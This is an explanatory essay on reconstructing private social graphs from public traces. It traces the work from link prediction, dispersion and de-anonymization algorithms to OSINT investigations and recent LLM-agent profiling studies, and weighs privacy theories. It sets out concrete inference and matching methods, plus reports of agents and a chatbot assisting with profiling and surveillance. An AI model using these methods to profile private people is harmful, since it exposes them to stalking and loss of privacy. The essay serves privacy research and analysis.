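# Language model agents that reconstruct private social graphs from public traces

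## What a private social graph is and what used to protect it

A social graph is a map of people and the ties between them, such as kinship, partnership, friendship, a shared employer or regular contact. Few people have written down all their own ties, and no single website lists them all. But many ties can be inferred from public traces, which are items about a person that a stranger can reach online, whoever posted them, including items on services open to any paying customer. A language model agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as searches and page visits, to complete a task. It can collect these traces and infer who a person's relatives, partners, colleagues and friends are. The hard cases concern private individuals, who have no public office or role that would justify scrutiny of the matter in question.

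Take an invented woman, Nora Velling, a hydrologist. Five public traces mention her or hint at her, and she posted none of them.

| Trace | Who put it online | Tie it suggests by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon results: Nora and one Tomas Reyl run for the same club and finish a second apart | The race organiser | Clubmates, perhaps training partners |
| Obituary of Edith Marsh, with a list of survivors that includes "her granddaughter Nora Velling and Nora's partner Tom" | An aunt | Grandmother and granddaughter, plus a partner without a surname |
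| Photo of a summer party at a research institute, with tags for Nora and one Ilse Karanth | The host | Two guests at one party |
| Ilse Karanth's doctoral thesis, with thanks to "N., who shared my office and two bad winters" | A university library | A close colleague without a name |
| Payment from Tomas Reyl to Nora, with the note "boiler, my half" | Tomas, who left his payment feed open | Flatmates, or joint owners of something with a boiler |

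Two further ties appear only when somebody combines traces. The obituary mentions Nora's partner without a surname, and the payment gives a surname but shows only a shared boiler. Together, they suggest that Tomas Reyl is Nora's partner. Similarly, the "N." in the thesis could be anyone, but the party photo places Nora and Ilse at the same institute, which suggests that they are close friends and not just fellow guests.

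Both conclusions could be wrong. Tom is a common name, and Nora might rent a room to one Tomas while she lives with another. Identity resolution means deciding whether two records or accounts belong to the same person, and a mistake at this step links Nora to a stranger.

Nora's ego network consists of Nora, the people tied to her, and the ties among those people. A dossier is a written profile of her compiled from many traces. Investigators who compile dossiers by hand from public sources call this work open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Lin, Pi and colleagues write in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that agents make it much easier because they combine search, tool use, extraction and synthesis in one workflow.

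### Four kinds of evidence for a tie

Declared evidence is a plain statement that the tie exists, such as the word "granddaughter" in the obituary. It is usually the most reliable kind of evidence, but it can become outdated, as when a wedding page stays online after a divorce.

Structural evidence comes from the shape of the graph. None of Nora's five traces is of this kind. But if Tomas's public friends list included Nora's aunt, two of her cousins and Ilse, the overlap would suggest a tie between him and Nora even if neither had listed the other.

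Co-presence evidence, such as the race or the party, puts two people in the same place at the same time. A single instance is weak evidence, since thousands of people may enter a race, but repetition strengthens it. Photographs matter here because software can now read them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and tested a profiling agent that transcribes background text in pictures and picks out the people in them to confirm relationships.

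Textual evidence is wording that implies a tie without stating it. A payment note that reads "Boiler, my half" suggests to a human reader that two people share a flat, but a program that only matches names would miss this. For a long time, this kind of evidence needed a human reader. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that earlier attacks on anonymity required either structured data that an algorithm could match or substantial manual effort by skilled investigators. Language models can read ordinary prose, so they can extract this evidence from acknowledgements and payment notes in bulk.

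### Why one person cannot hide a tie

Either person in a social tie can reveal it. Even if Nora closes all her accounts, her aunt may still name her as a relative in a family obituary.

One person's caution does little to keep their ties private, as a rough calculation shows. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that people can keep track of one another in groups of up to about 150. Suppose Nora has 150 ties, and each of those people independently has only a 2% chance of revealing their tie to her. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^150, or about 5%. Real disclosures are not independent (one wedding album can expose forty ties at once), so the figure is only an illustration.

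Institutions also reveal ties. Chen and colleagues describe universities, employers and community groups that publish newsletters and award lists for ordinary reasons. These institutions see no privacy violation in the material and do not want to delete it. When the researchers showed 30 volunteers what their agent had found, three quarters discovered information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said it was out of their control.

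A relationship may not stay private even when neither person mentions it publicly. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one volunteer's dossier named the volunteer's father, which surprised the volunteer "since neither of us ever wrote this publicly".

### Precision, recall and base rate

Evaluating a claim that a method "finds" ties requires at least two numbers, precision and recall. Suppose 1,000 people might be tied to Nora and 20 of them are. The base rate, the share of people examined who are tied to her, is then 2%. If a method names 25 people and 15 of them are right, its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of all correct answers that it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

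The method made ten errors even though it wrongly picked only about 1% of the 980 people who have no tie to Nora. With the same error rates in a city of 100,000 people that contains the same 20 ties, it would still find 15 of them but would also wrongly pick about 1,000 people, so its precision would drop to about 1.5%. The drop is due entirely to the lower base rate of ties.

A method can raise its precision by abstaining when it is unsure, but this lowers its recall. Precision also depends on the test conditions. Lermen and colleagues note that when the prior chance of a match is very low, any guess is likely to be false, but most of their experiments assume that every account has a true match among the candidates. They call this a best-case scenario and analyse harder conditions separately. To interpret a high precision figure, a reader therefore needs to know how many people the method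 had to choose among and how often a true match was among them.

### Obscurity, aggregation and context

Practical obscurity is the privacy a person has because public facts about them are too scattered or too hard to collect. It still protected most people in 1999, when Scott McNealy, the head of Sun Microsystems, said, "You have zero privacy anyway." The facts about them were often public, but nobody had a reason to spend days putting them together. Paleka and colleagues, who measured how much agents have since reduced that effort, write that the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation.

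The legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog and the information scientist Frederic Stutzman tried to make the idea precise enough for courts to use. In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), they propose that online information is obscure if it lacks at least one of four factors that people need to discover or understand it: search visibility, unprotected access, identification and clarity. Among Nora's traces, the library's copy of the thesis lacks search visibility if general search engines do not index it, and the payment feed lacks unprotected access if only account holders can open it. The photo would lack identification without its tags, and "N." lacks clarity for anyone who does not know the office.

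Obscurity in this sense differs from anonymity. In an example from Hartzog and Stutzman, a stranger who overhears gossip can see who is talking but still learns nothing, because the stranger does not know whom the gossip is about. Social connections are among the things an observer must know to make sense of a person, and a reconstructed social graph supplies them. The graph therefore removes obscurity from other traces too. Once a reader knows who Tom is, for example, they can understand every page that mentions a Tom near Nora.

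Obscurity always protected some people better than others. A 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society acknowledges that skilled, determined searchers with the right tools can always find what they want, while the effort deters less committed ones. Obscurity therefore did little for someone with a rich opponent in court or an obsessive former partner, but it did a great deal for everybody else because nobody had the resources to investigate a whole town.

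Practical obscurity explains why people were safe. It does not explain what is wrong with assembling facts that are harmless one by one. The law professor Daniel Solove gave that problem a name, aggregation, in Solove (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*|

A chart by Enterprivacy Consulting Group, based on a catalogue of the different problems that people call privacy, defines aggregation as combining various pieces of personal information. It gives the example of a credit bureau that joins one person's payment histories from several creditors. The joined record supports conclusions that no single creditor could draw. Chen and colleagues report that their agent used one volunteer's hobby posts to identify weekday locations around a workplace in one city and regular weekend locations in another. From these it inferred where the family home was, a fact that no single source contained, and the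 volunteer confirmed it.

Identifying aggregation as a privacy problem does not settle which aggregations are wrong, since credit bureaus, biographers and stalkers all aggregate information about people. María Angel and Ryan Calo argue more generally that Solove's approach gives no useful way to determine what constitutes a privacy problem. Solove (2026) answers that privacy is a plurality of different things with family resemblances, and that a definition that omits some of them may leave them unprotected. That is a fair defence of cataloguing privacy problems, but anyone who has to judge Nora's dossier still needs a way to determine whether compiling it was wrong.

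In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed contextual integrity as an alternative benchmark for privacy. The theory ties protection to the norms of the setting in which information moves. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share their physical condition but not their salary. He adds that being in a public place does not mean that "anything goes". Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe each flow of information: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle, which is the terms on which the information passes.

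In the obituary, the sender is the aunt, the recipients are neighbours and old friends, the subjects are Edith and her family, the information type is kinship, and the principle is that people should hear of a death and come to the funeral. If someone copies the sentence into a dossier for a stranger, the information type stays the same but the recipient and the principle change, and on Nissenbaum's account that can be enough for a violation. The theory is weaker where people disagree about the norm, as they do here. Chen and colleagues asked 60 people to rate privacy harms, and the participants judged insights combined from several sources to be significantly worse than inferences from one document. But when asked whether investigating public information is an invasion at all, they gave answers spread across the whole scale, from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

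### The case for free use of public facts

People at the "not an invasion" end have a serious argument. The race organiser published the results for people to read, and the aunt wanted the town to know. Someone who reads both and draws a conclusion hasn't broken in anywhere, betrayed a confidence or taken anything from Nora. Much of free inquiry works the same way. A reporter connects a minister to a contractor, a historian reconstructs a family, and a tenant finds out who really owns the building, all without asking permission from the people in the records. If the reporter needed permission, the minister could block the story. On this view, it is better to punish stalking, fraud and threats, and to leave reading and reasoning alone. Hartzog and Stutzman write that courts and lawmakers have often started from a similar premise, that whatever any hypothetical person could find online counts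 as public.

This argument is stronger because a tie involves two people. If Nora had a right to keep her family ties secret, she could silence her aunt, who is talking about her own family too.

The "already public" defence is accurate about the traces but not about the tie between Nora and Tomas, which was on no page until somebody inferred it. The openness of the sources therefore doesn't settle the matter for either side. Defenders can reply that an inference is only a thought, and that nobody should need a licence to think. That reply is convincing for a reporter investigating one minister, but less so for a system that draws the same inferences about every resident of a town, because looking once took so much effort that people needed a reason to do it.

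### Traits, names and ties

Research on this subject mixes three tasks. Attribute inference means deducing a trait that a person did not state, such as Nora's age or home town. De-anonymization means attaching a real name to an anonymous or pseudonymous record, or linking two pseudonymous accounts. An example is showing that Nora writes a nameless blog about rivers. Tie recovery means finding out how people are connected, such as that Tomas is Nora's partner and Ilse is her friend.

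Inferring personal traits, identifying anonymous accounts and mapping social ties are easily conflated. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of what the chatbot will help with, groups classifying political ideology, unmasking anonymous accounts and mapping social graphs from communication metadata under one heading. It gives one overall figure of 70.6% for the 17 requests under that heading, so requests about ties can't be assessed separately. The results of one task can also help with another. When Lermen and colleagues removed identifying details from online profiles to test whether an agent could name the owners, they kept the names of connected people because they considered them too broad to identify anyone on their own. An agent can therefore use known ties as clues to a profile owner's name, then use the name to look for more ties.

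Success means something different in each task. A trait usually has one right value, often from a short list, and an account has one owner, but a person has an unknown number of ties, each involving somebody else whom the method must also identify correctly. Measuring recall requires a full list of the true ties, which perhaps only the person concerned could write. Researchers who study naming can work around the lack of an answer key. Lermen and colleagues took accounts whose owners had linked them to a real identity, removed the link and checked whether their system could restore it. The same method works for ties only where somebody has declared them, and declared ties are easier to infer than undeclared ones.

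Most published tests measure traits or names. Chen and colleagues' agent found details of personal and professional relationships, but they scored the number and accuracy of facts per person and did not count how many of a person's ties the agent had found or missed. Paleka and colleagues came closer to measuring ties by asking directly about the family and relationships of consenting volunteers.

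## 2003–2017: algorithms that find hidden ties and hidden names

Computer scientists worked on two halves of this problem long before language models could browse the web. Some looked for ties missing from a network's records, and others restored names that publishers had removed from their records. Both groups worked with lists of who knows whom, tables of film ratings and the coordinates of photographs, so neither needed software that could read sentences.

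### Counting shared contacts

Link prediction means guessing from known ties which other ties exist or will soon form. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2007) formalised the prediction of future ties in *The Link-Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, work they first presented in 2003. Most of their methods score every unconnected pair of people and rank the pairs. The simplest score is the number of contacts the two people share.

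A refinement comes from Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar, who wanted to decide when two personal home pages were related and gave more weight to rare features in common. For people, the Adamic–Adar score is a sum over the shared contacts:

score(x, y) = Σ 1 / ln(number of contacts that the shared contact has)

Suppose Nora and Tomas share three contacts: a neighbour with 5 contacts, a colleague with 10 and the secretary of the running club with 100. The neighbour adds 1/ln(5) = 0.62, the colleague 0.43 and the secretary 0.22, for a total of 1.27. The neighbour counts almost three times as much as the secretary because the neighbour's circle is smaller. Five contacts form only 10 pairs, and any two of them have probably met, while 100 contacts form 4,950 pairs, most of which may have only the running club in common.

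Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested the scores on co-authorship networks from five fields of physics. They built the networks from papers of 1994–1996 and tried to predict who would write together for the first time in 1997–1999, counting only authors with at least three papers in each period. Each method predicted as many pairs as there were new collaborations, so its precision equaled its recall.

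In condensed-matter physics there were 1,150 new collaborations. Adamic–Adar found 92 of them, or 8%, and a simple count of shared co-authors found 69, or 6%. Adamic–Adar was 54 times as accurate as random guessing, which had a 0.147% chance of being right, but 92% of its predictions were wrong. The best result in any field was about 16%, from a more elaborate method.

How far a method beats chance also depends heavily on who is in the pool. The same plain count beat chance by a factor of 6 among authors at two theoretical computer science conferences, and by a factor of 147 in a database that covered many subjects. Random guesses are easier to beat in a mixed pool because they usually pair people from unrelated fields.

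Between 71% and 83% of the physicists' new collaborations joined people who had no co-author in common, so no score built on shared contacts could have done very well on them. Giving extra weight to rare contacts, as Adamic–Adar does, does not always help. Adamic–Adar did worse than a plain count of shared contacts in astrophysics. *Predicting Missing Links via Local Information* (Zhou, Lü and Zhang, 2009) compared nine such measures on six networks and found that the plain count did best overall, followed by Adamic–Adar.

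### Finding the partner among the friends

Counting shared contacts is a poor way to identify romantic partners. Nora may share fifteen friends with a colleague, all from their institute, and only four with her partner, Tomas: her cousin, a clubmate, a friend from university and Ilse. Those four are stronger evidence of a romantic relationship because they come from separate parts of her life.

Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, turned this into a measure called dispersion. For Nora and one of her friends, it is the number of pairs of their mutual friends who are not friends with each other and share no friend in Nora's ego network other than Nora and that friend. Tomas and Nora's four mutual friends form six pairs. If none of the four know each other or share any other friend, his dispersion is 6. The colleague's fifteen form 105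 pairs, but if they all know each other, her dispersion is 0.

Dispersion works better when divided by the number of shared friends, which gives Tomas 6/4 = 1.5. The version that worked best repeats the calculation and gives more weight to shared friends who score highly.

Backstrom worked at Facebook, which gave the pair an unusually large set of known couples to test against. They took about 1.3 million users aged 20 or over, each with between 50 and 2,000 friends and a partner named in the profile. They hid each partner's identity and checked how often each measure ranked that person first among the user's friends. A random guess would be right at most 2% of the time.

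| Users | Shared friends | Dispersion, best version | Photos together | Views of the friend's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 50.6% | 41.5% | 30.1% |
| Married | 32.1% | 60.7% | 44.9% | 21.0% |
| In a relationship | 13.2% | 34.4% | 34.7% | 44.1% |

Dispersion did better on older relationships, since a couple needs time to meet each other's friends, while profile views did better on new ones. A program that combined 120 measures of both kinds ranked the partner first 70.5% of the time. When dispersion missed, it often picked a relative. For married users, the top-ranked friend was the spouse or a family member in over 75% of cases.

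But every user in this test had a partner to find. Backstrom and Kleinberg also tried to predict whether each of about 129,000 users, 40% of them single, was in a relationship. Guessing "in a relationship" for everybody was right 59.8% of the time. Measures of network shape raised that only to 61.6%, while age, gender, country and time on the site reached 67.9%. Single people also have sisters and old friends who know everyone in their lives, so running the calculation on Nora would always produce a top-ranked name, even if she had no partner and the name was her cousin's.

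### Rebuilding a network from partial lists

Facebook could run that calculation on any of its users, but outsiders saw much less. From September 2007, visitors without an account could see a public listing for each user, which showed a name, a photograph and ten friends, reduced to eight by January 2009.

In *Eight Friends Are Enough*, Bonneau, Anderson and colleagues (2009) measured how much an outsider could work out about a social network from eight of each member's friends. They collected the friendships among 15,043 Stanford students and 18,273 Harvard students, kept eight random friends per student, and compared calculations on this sample with the same calculations on the full network.

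The students averaged about 120 friends, and each list showed eight of them. A friendship is visible if it appears on either person's list, so if every student had exactly 120 friends, about 13% of all friendships would show. Popular students also appear on many other people's lists, which reveals how popular they are. A simple estimate of a student's number of friends multiplies the number of lists on which the student appears by the average number of friends, then divides by eight. At Harvard, where the average was 116, a student on 20 lists would have an estimated 20 × 116 / 8 = 290 friends.

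The researchers used a refined version of this estimate to pick 1,000 Harvard students whose friend counts added up to 90% of the total for the 1,000 students with the most friends. They also divided the students into social groups. The division scored 92% as high as one based on complete friend lists on modularity, which measures how far ties inside groups exceed what chance would produce. They then simulated an attacker who took over the best-placed 10% of Stanford accounts. The attacker could intercept 51.9% of messages that travelled along the shortest chains of friends when planning from the full network, and 49.8% when planning from eight friends per person.

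The researchers could see who was popular, who clustered together and who connected different groups, but they did not try to work out the missing friendships. They assumed that Facebook picked the eight friends at random, but noticed signs that it favoured friends near the visitor.

The listings were easy to collect. One desktop computer fetched about 250,000 a day, so covering all of Facebook, then about 175 million users, would have taken roughly 800 machine-days. Users could opt out, but Bonneau reported in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Facebook Giving a Bit Too Much Away* that only 3 of his more than 500 friends had.

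*The High-School Profiling Attack*, by Dey, Ding and Ross, targeted particular people, all of them minors, whom social networks tried hard to protect. The sites banned young children, left minors out of searches by school or city, and showed strangers only minimal versions of their profiles. These protections were weak because some children had lied about their age to join. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 is recorded as an adult at the real age of 15, and the site then drops its protections.

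NYU-Poly's *Online Privacy Laws Put Children at Greater Risk of Predators, Phishing* reports that the team gathered these pupils' friend lists and used statistical analysis to find most of the pupils at a target school, including those who had registered truthfully. An account that appears on the lists of many pupils in one year group probably belongs to another pupil. The lists also reveal some of the friends of a pupil who has hidden their own list, since the pupil still appears on those friends' lists. NYU-Poly also reports that the researchers could match under-18s whose profiles did not show a school to their school and graduating class.

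The researchers blamed COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy that led sites to exclude under-13s. They argued that without it, much less information about minors would leak to third parties. That may be right about teenagers, who would have had less reason to lie about their age, but the argument leaves out that the sites would also hold accurate records of many more small children.

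### People who never joined

People who stay off a social network still appear in other people's address books. Science News Explores' *Social networks can learn about you through your friends* describes a shadow profile as a set of predictions that a network can make about a person from what others share. The public learned of the idea in 2013, when a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of about 6 million users.

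Suppose Tomas joins a social network and uploads an address book that lists Nora and her aunt, neither of whom uses the network. The operator can try to guess whether the two women know each other. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) trained a program to make this kind of guess from the confirmed ties among members and the members' email contacts outside the network. They could deduce "a substantial proportion" of the ties between non-members, even on cautious assumptions about how many people join and how many members share their contacts.

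The program judged only pairs of non-members whom the same member knew, which made its task easier than predicting ties between any two non-members. Two people in one address book are far more likely to know each other than two people picked from a city, so the base rate was high. A real operator would have the same advantage, because it holds the address books that members share.

In 2017, David Garcia predicted traits instead of ties, using archived data from Friendster, a social network that had already closed. He retraced the network's growth, treating people who had not yet joined as outsiders. Members' profiles and contact lists predicted the outsiders' relationship status and sexual orientation better than chance. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, so each new member's decision to join affected the privacy of people who had not joined.

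### Coincidences in time and place

An outsider may not need a list of contacts to work out who is friends with whom. In 2010, as Knight reported in *Online photo coincidences betray your friends*, David Crandall and colleagues looked for friendships in the locations that cameras and phones had attached to some 38 million photos by about half a million people on Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

The team divided the world into cells one degree (roughly 100 kilometres) on each side. For every pair of users, they counted the cells in which both had taken a photo within a day of each other. A pair with two such cells had about a 1% chance of being contacts on Flickr, around 100 times the usual rate. A pair with five had about a 60% chance.

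A simplified model from the same team helps explain how evidence as coarse as "the same 100 kilometres, within a day" can become so strong. The model has 7,500 people, each with one friend, and 100 places. Each day, each pair of friends has a 5% chance of going somewhere together, and otherwise each person picks a place at random. Strangers are therefore in the same place on 1% of days, and friends on 5.95% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01).

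The odds that two people picked at random are friends start at 1 to 7,498, and each coincidence multiplies those odds by 5.95. Friendship therefore remains very unlikely after one coincidence. If someone watches the pair for two days and they coincide on both, the probability of friendship is about 0.5%. If they coincide on all five days of a five-day watch, it is about 50%, because 5.95 to the fifth power is roughly 7,460, which is close to 7,498.

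In the model, only friendship brings two people to the same place more often than chance. Real people also coincide for other reasons. For example, two birdwatchers may follow the same migration for years and never speak. The team also built a second version of the model in which friends choose similar destinations even when they travel separately. The 60% figure covers only pairs who had coincided in five cells, so it doesn't measure how many friendships produce no such coincidences. A Flickr contact is also only a rough proxy for a friend.

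Later researchers moved to denser records of people's movements. *One Model, Many Cities* describes an early method that considered both how often two people met at a location and how popular that location was. This follows the logic of Adamic–Adar, with places instead of contacts, so a meeting at a remote reservoir counts for more than one at a railway station. The paper adds that many later methods still depend on data with known friendships, which limits where they can be used.

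### Matching films to people

Rare details shared by two records can also reveal a name missing from one of them. In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better recommendation system and published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers for contestants to use. It removed the names but left the ratings and dates. Netflix said that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify themselves reliably in the data.

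Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed otherwise in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*. Their attacker knows a few films that someone has seen, with approximate ratings and dates. A program compares these clues with every subscriber's record. Each matching film counts in proportion to 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), the same discount that Adamic–Adar applies to well-connected contacts, so an obscure horror film counts for much more than a blockbuster. The program accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, and otherwise reports no match.

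A few clues are enough to identify a record because a wrong record is unlikely to match them all. If a wrong record has at most a 1 in 10 chance of matching any one clue, it has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of matching eight independent clues. With 480,189 records in the file, the expected number of false matches is then at most about 0.005. Each extra clue cuts that number at least tenfold, so a file ten times as large would need only one more clue to keep it as low.

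In real ratings data, Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out 99% of records using eight ratings, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

Netflix had published records for fewer than one in eight of its subscribers, so an attacker's target might not be in the file. To test this case, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the program again. With high probability, it reported no match instead of returning the most similar remaining record. Few of the tie-finding tests described above included such a check.

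The researchers took the clues behind the 99% figure from the Netflix records themselves and then added errors, so the figure shows how distinctive the records were if an attacker already had the clues. They also tried the attack with outside clues, film ratings that people had posted under their own names on the Internet Movie Database. According to NYU-Poly's account, they identified "several" people this way. Those people's Netflix histories suggested political preferences that their public ratings had not disclosed.

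Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that the release should be judged by whether it harmed any subscriber, even if the average subscriber didn't care who knew what they watched. They added that the damage lasts, because people whose film histories have been linked to their names can't discuss those films under a new pseudonym without the risk that someone will recognise them. In 2026, researchers tried language models on a version of the same problem.

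### Putting names back on a network

Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, showed that an attacker who prepares in advance can learn whether two chosen people have a tie, even when the released network contains only unnamed dots and lines. Before the operator releases the network, the attacker creates a few accounts, links them to the targets and gives them a distinctive pattern of links to one another. After the release, the attacker searches the graph for that pattern and follows the links from the planted accounts to the targets. The number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so even a large network requires very few.

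In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) doubted that an attack using planted fake accounts could work on a large scale. Fake accounts are hard to create in a record of phone calls, and many networks record a tie only when both sides confirm it. Real users also rarely link back to strangers, so a cluster of fake accounts with only outgoing links stands out. They searched a copy of the blogging site LiveJournal, with 5.3 million users, for natural groups of seven accounts that had the planted pattern and no incoming links. They found none, so an operator could catch the attacker by looking for such groups.

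Their own attack needed only a second network with names on it, and no accounts. Suppose an attacker has a named copy of the contacts on Flickr and an anonymous copy of who follows whom on Twitter. The attacker first identifies a few people who appear in both, whom the researchers called seeds. Suppose two of them are Nora and Ilse. If one unnamed Twitter account has ties to both women, and Tomas is the only person on Flickr with ties to both, the account is probably his. The attacker can then use Tomas's account to help identify his friends, and repeat the process with each new match.

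Several checks keep errors from spreading. The program adjusts for the number of ties each account has, so that celebrities don't match everybody. As in the Netflix attack, it requires the best match to have a clear lead over the runner-up. It also runs the comparison in reverse and keeps a match only if both directions agree. It revisits early matches once it has more evidence. In networks of 100,000 to a million people, 30 to 150 seeds were enough.

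The Twitter graph had 224,000 users and the Flickr graph 3.3 million. Among users whom the researchers could verify on both sites, the program identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and gave no answer for about 57%. The names it gave for these users were right about 72% of the time, even though less than 15% of the users' relationships appeared on both sites. A real attacker would have done worse, because most people on one site have no account on the other, and any name the program gave them would be wrong.

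For an online contest, Kaggle published an anonymous network and asked entrants to predict its missing links. *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how the winners recognised the network as Flickr's and matched people in it to their Flickr accounts. Once they had matched two people, they could look up whether the two were linked instead of predicting it. The paper compares the spread of matches to an epidemic: with too few initial matches, or seeds, it dies out, and with enough it reaches most of the network.

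*An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) reduced the dependence on seeds. Its classifier used 10 seeds to find 16.74% of the true matches between two overlapping Flickr samples of about 50,000 users each, at a false positive rate of 1%. If that rate applies to each pair of accounts, a search for one person among 50,000 would return around 500 wrong candidates.

### Why ordinary people seldom had to worry

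A jealous acquaintance of Nora's could not have learned anything about her just by reading these papers. Calculating dispersion required her friends list and the ties among everyone on it. The average network in Backstrom and Kleinberg's data had 291 people and 6,652 ties, and Facebook held all of that information. Finding her in an anonymous network required a copy of that network, a second network with names, and enough seeds to start. Somebody also had to write a program to collect the data, usually for one website, and rewrite it when the site changed its pages.

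The methods were also better suited to identifying many people than to finding one particular person. A marketer can use a list of mostly correct names, but a stalker gains nothing if the target is among the 57% for whom the program returns no match. People with few contacts were especially hard to match because the network attacks relied only on ties.

This protection was weaker against the companies that ran the networks, which had the data and the engineers to apply such methods to everybody at once. It was also weaker for schoolchildren. NYU-Poly stressed that the attack on pupils took only modest crawling and simple data mining.

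For strangers, the largest obstacle was that these methods needed evidence already organized as data. Every film in the Netflix file had its own column, and every tie on Flickr was already recorded as a link between two accounts. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg suggested that paper titles and researchers' institutions might improve their predictions, but someone would first have had to convert those into data. Their program could not have used the thanks to "N." in Ilse's thesis, because it contained nothing the program could count.

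## 2014–2022: reporters and investigators map networks by hand

A human reader can start to identify the "N." who is thanked by finding out who shared an office with Ilse. Reporters and investigators build networks from clues like this, one tie at a time. Valdis Krebs, a consultant who normally mapped working relationships inside companies, wanted to map the network of the 19 men who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. He did so from newspaper reports in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks* (2002).

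He graded each tie by how much time the two men had spent together. Living together or taking the same classes made a strong tie, travelling together a moderate one, and a single transaction a weak one. For several weeks, he found about one new person or tie a day in the newspapers. After several stories about a cell in Detroit proved false within a week, he became much more careful about what he added.

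The finished map had surprisingly few ties. The average distance between two hijackers was 4.75 steps, and many who boarded the same flight were more than two steps apart. Six temporary ties, formed at meetings such as one in Las Vegas, cut the average to 2.79. The strongest ties dated from school and training camps, but the men hardly used them in America, so a method that counted recent meetings would have rated those ties as weak.

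Krebs knew that he was missing people and that adding one more conspirator could change who appeared to be at the centre. He also warned against guilt by association, since a link to a terrorist is reason to investigate someone but not proof of guilt. He had the benefit of hindsight, because investigators found the connections quickly once they knew whom to look at. Picking 19 conspirators out of a whole population is far harder.

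### From a known fact to a name

An investigation usually starts with a detail that seems reliable, such as a photograph or a travel date. The investigator looks for accounts and people connected to it, then tries to rule out each candidate, because many turn out to be different people with the same name.

Bellingcat's *Skripal Poisoning Suspect Dr. Alexander Mishkin, Hero of Russia* (2018) describes one such search in unusual detail. British prosecutors had charged two men, who had travelled as "Boshirov" and "Petrov", over the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. Bellingcat, a nonprofit that investigates mostly from online sources, had already identified "Boshirov" as Anatoliy Chepiga, a colonel in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

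The team had photographs of "Petrov" and the file behind his cover passport. Image searches and a check of everyone registered at Chepiga's old address failed to identify him. The team then guessed that his cover identity kept his real first name, patronymic (a middle name formed from the father's name) and birth date, because another GRU officer's cover identity had kept most of these details. Old databases of St Petersburg residents contained one exact match, Alexander Mishkin.

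A single exact match is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 100 men in a large city were born on a given day, and one man in 200 has a particular first name and patronymic. A search based on a wrong guess would then still match at least one innocent man about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995^100).

Bellingcat therefore kept testing the match. Mishkin's old address was opposite a military medical academy, and two people registered at the address had graduated from the academy. A man with the same full name lived in Moscow, but the team treated him as a possible namesake until a later record showed Mishkin's birth date and the address of GRU headquarters. The team also wrote to hundreds of the academy's graduates, one of whom recognised Mishkin as "Petrov". Its Russian partner, The Insider, sent a reporter to Mishkin's home village, where residents recognised the man in the police photographs.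 This evidence was especially valuable because it did not depend on the databases.

### What the software left to the analyst

Software already automated some of this work. SpiderFoot runs many lookups and combines the results, and Maltego draws people, accounts and addresses as a graph. Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, write that such programs take considerable expertise to set up and interpret. They add that existing tools produce false positives and leave analysts to combine the fragments, infer what isn't stated and judge what is relevant.

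From Nora's traces, a graph tool could have drawn one line from her to Tomas for the payment and another to Ilse for the tagged photo. An analyst would still have had to decide whether the "Tom" in the obituary was Tomas Reyl. The software saved time on collection, but reading ordinary prose and working out which traces referred to the same person remained slow, skilled work.

### Officers, and the families around them

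In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk after someone poisoned him. Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) describes how the team and its partners searched for passengers whose trips matched his. They found three men on one booking. Two had no tax number, car or registered home, and someone's phone contacts listed the third as "FSB", Russia's domestic security service. Bellingcat treated the label only as a lead. Further travel records showed that members of the group had repeatedly flown to cities when Navalny was visiting, and phone records led to their colleagues and supervisor.

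The reasoning is similar to that of the Flickr study, in which repeated coincidences suggested a friendship. Here the coincidences involved a third person, Navalny, so they were much harder to explain innocently.

Nearly all the ties that Bellingcat exposed were working relationships between state agents, and they bore directly on an attempted murder that the Russian government denied. That made a very strong case for publishing them. One more personal tie was an officer's marriage. Bellingcat learned his wife's maiden name from social media, and it matched the surname on his false papers. The match was evidence, although she had no part in the story.

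The investigators' sources are harder to defend than their purpose. Much of the data came from leaks and from a black market supplied by employees of banks, phone companies and the police. Bellingcat acknowledged the "obvious and terrifying privacy implications" of that market, where a jealous husband could buy the same records. Stolen call records don't really count as open-source intelligence. The Nation Thailand's *Bellingcat breaks stories that newsrooms envy* describes these methods in its headline as ones that newsrooms avoid.

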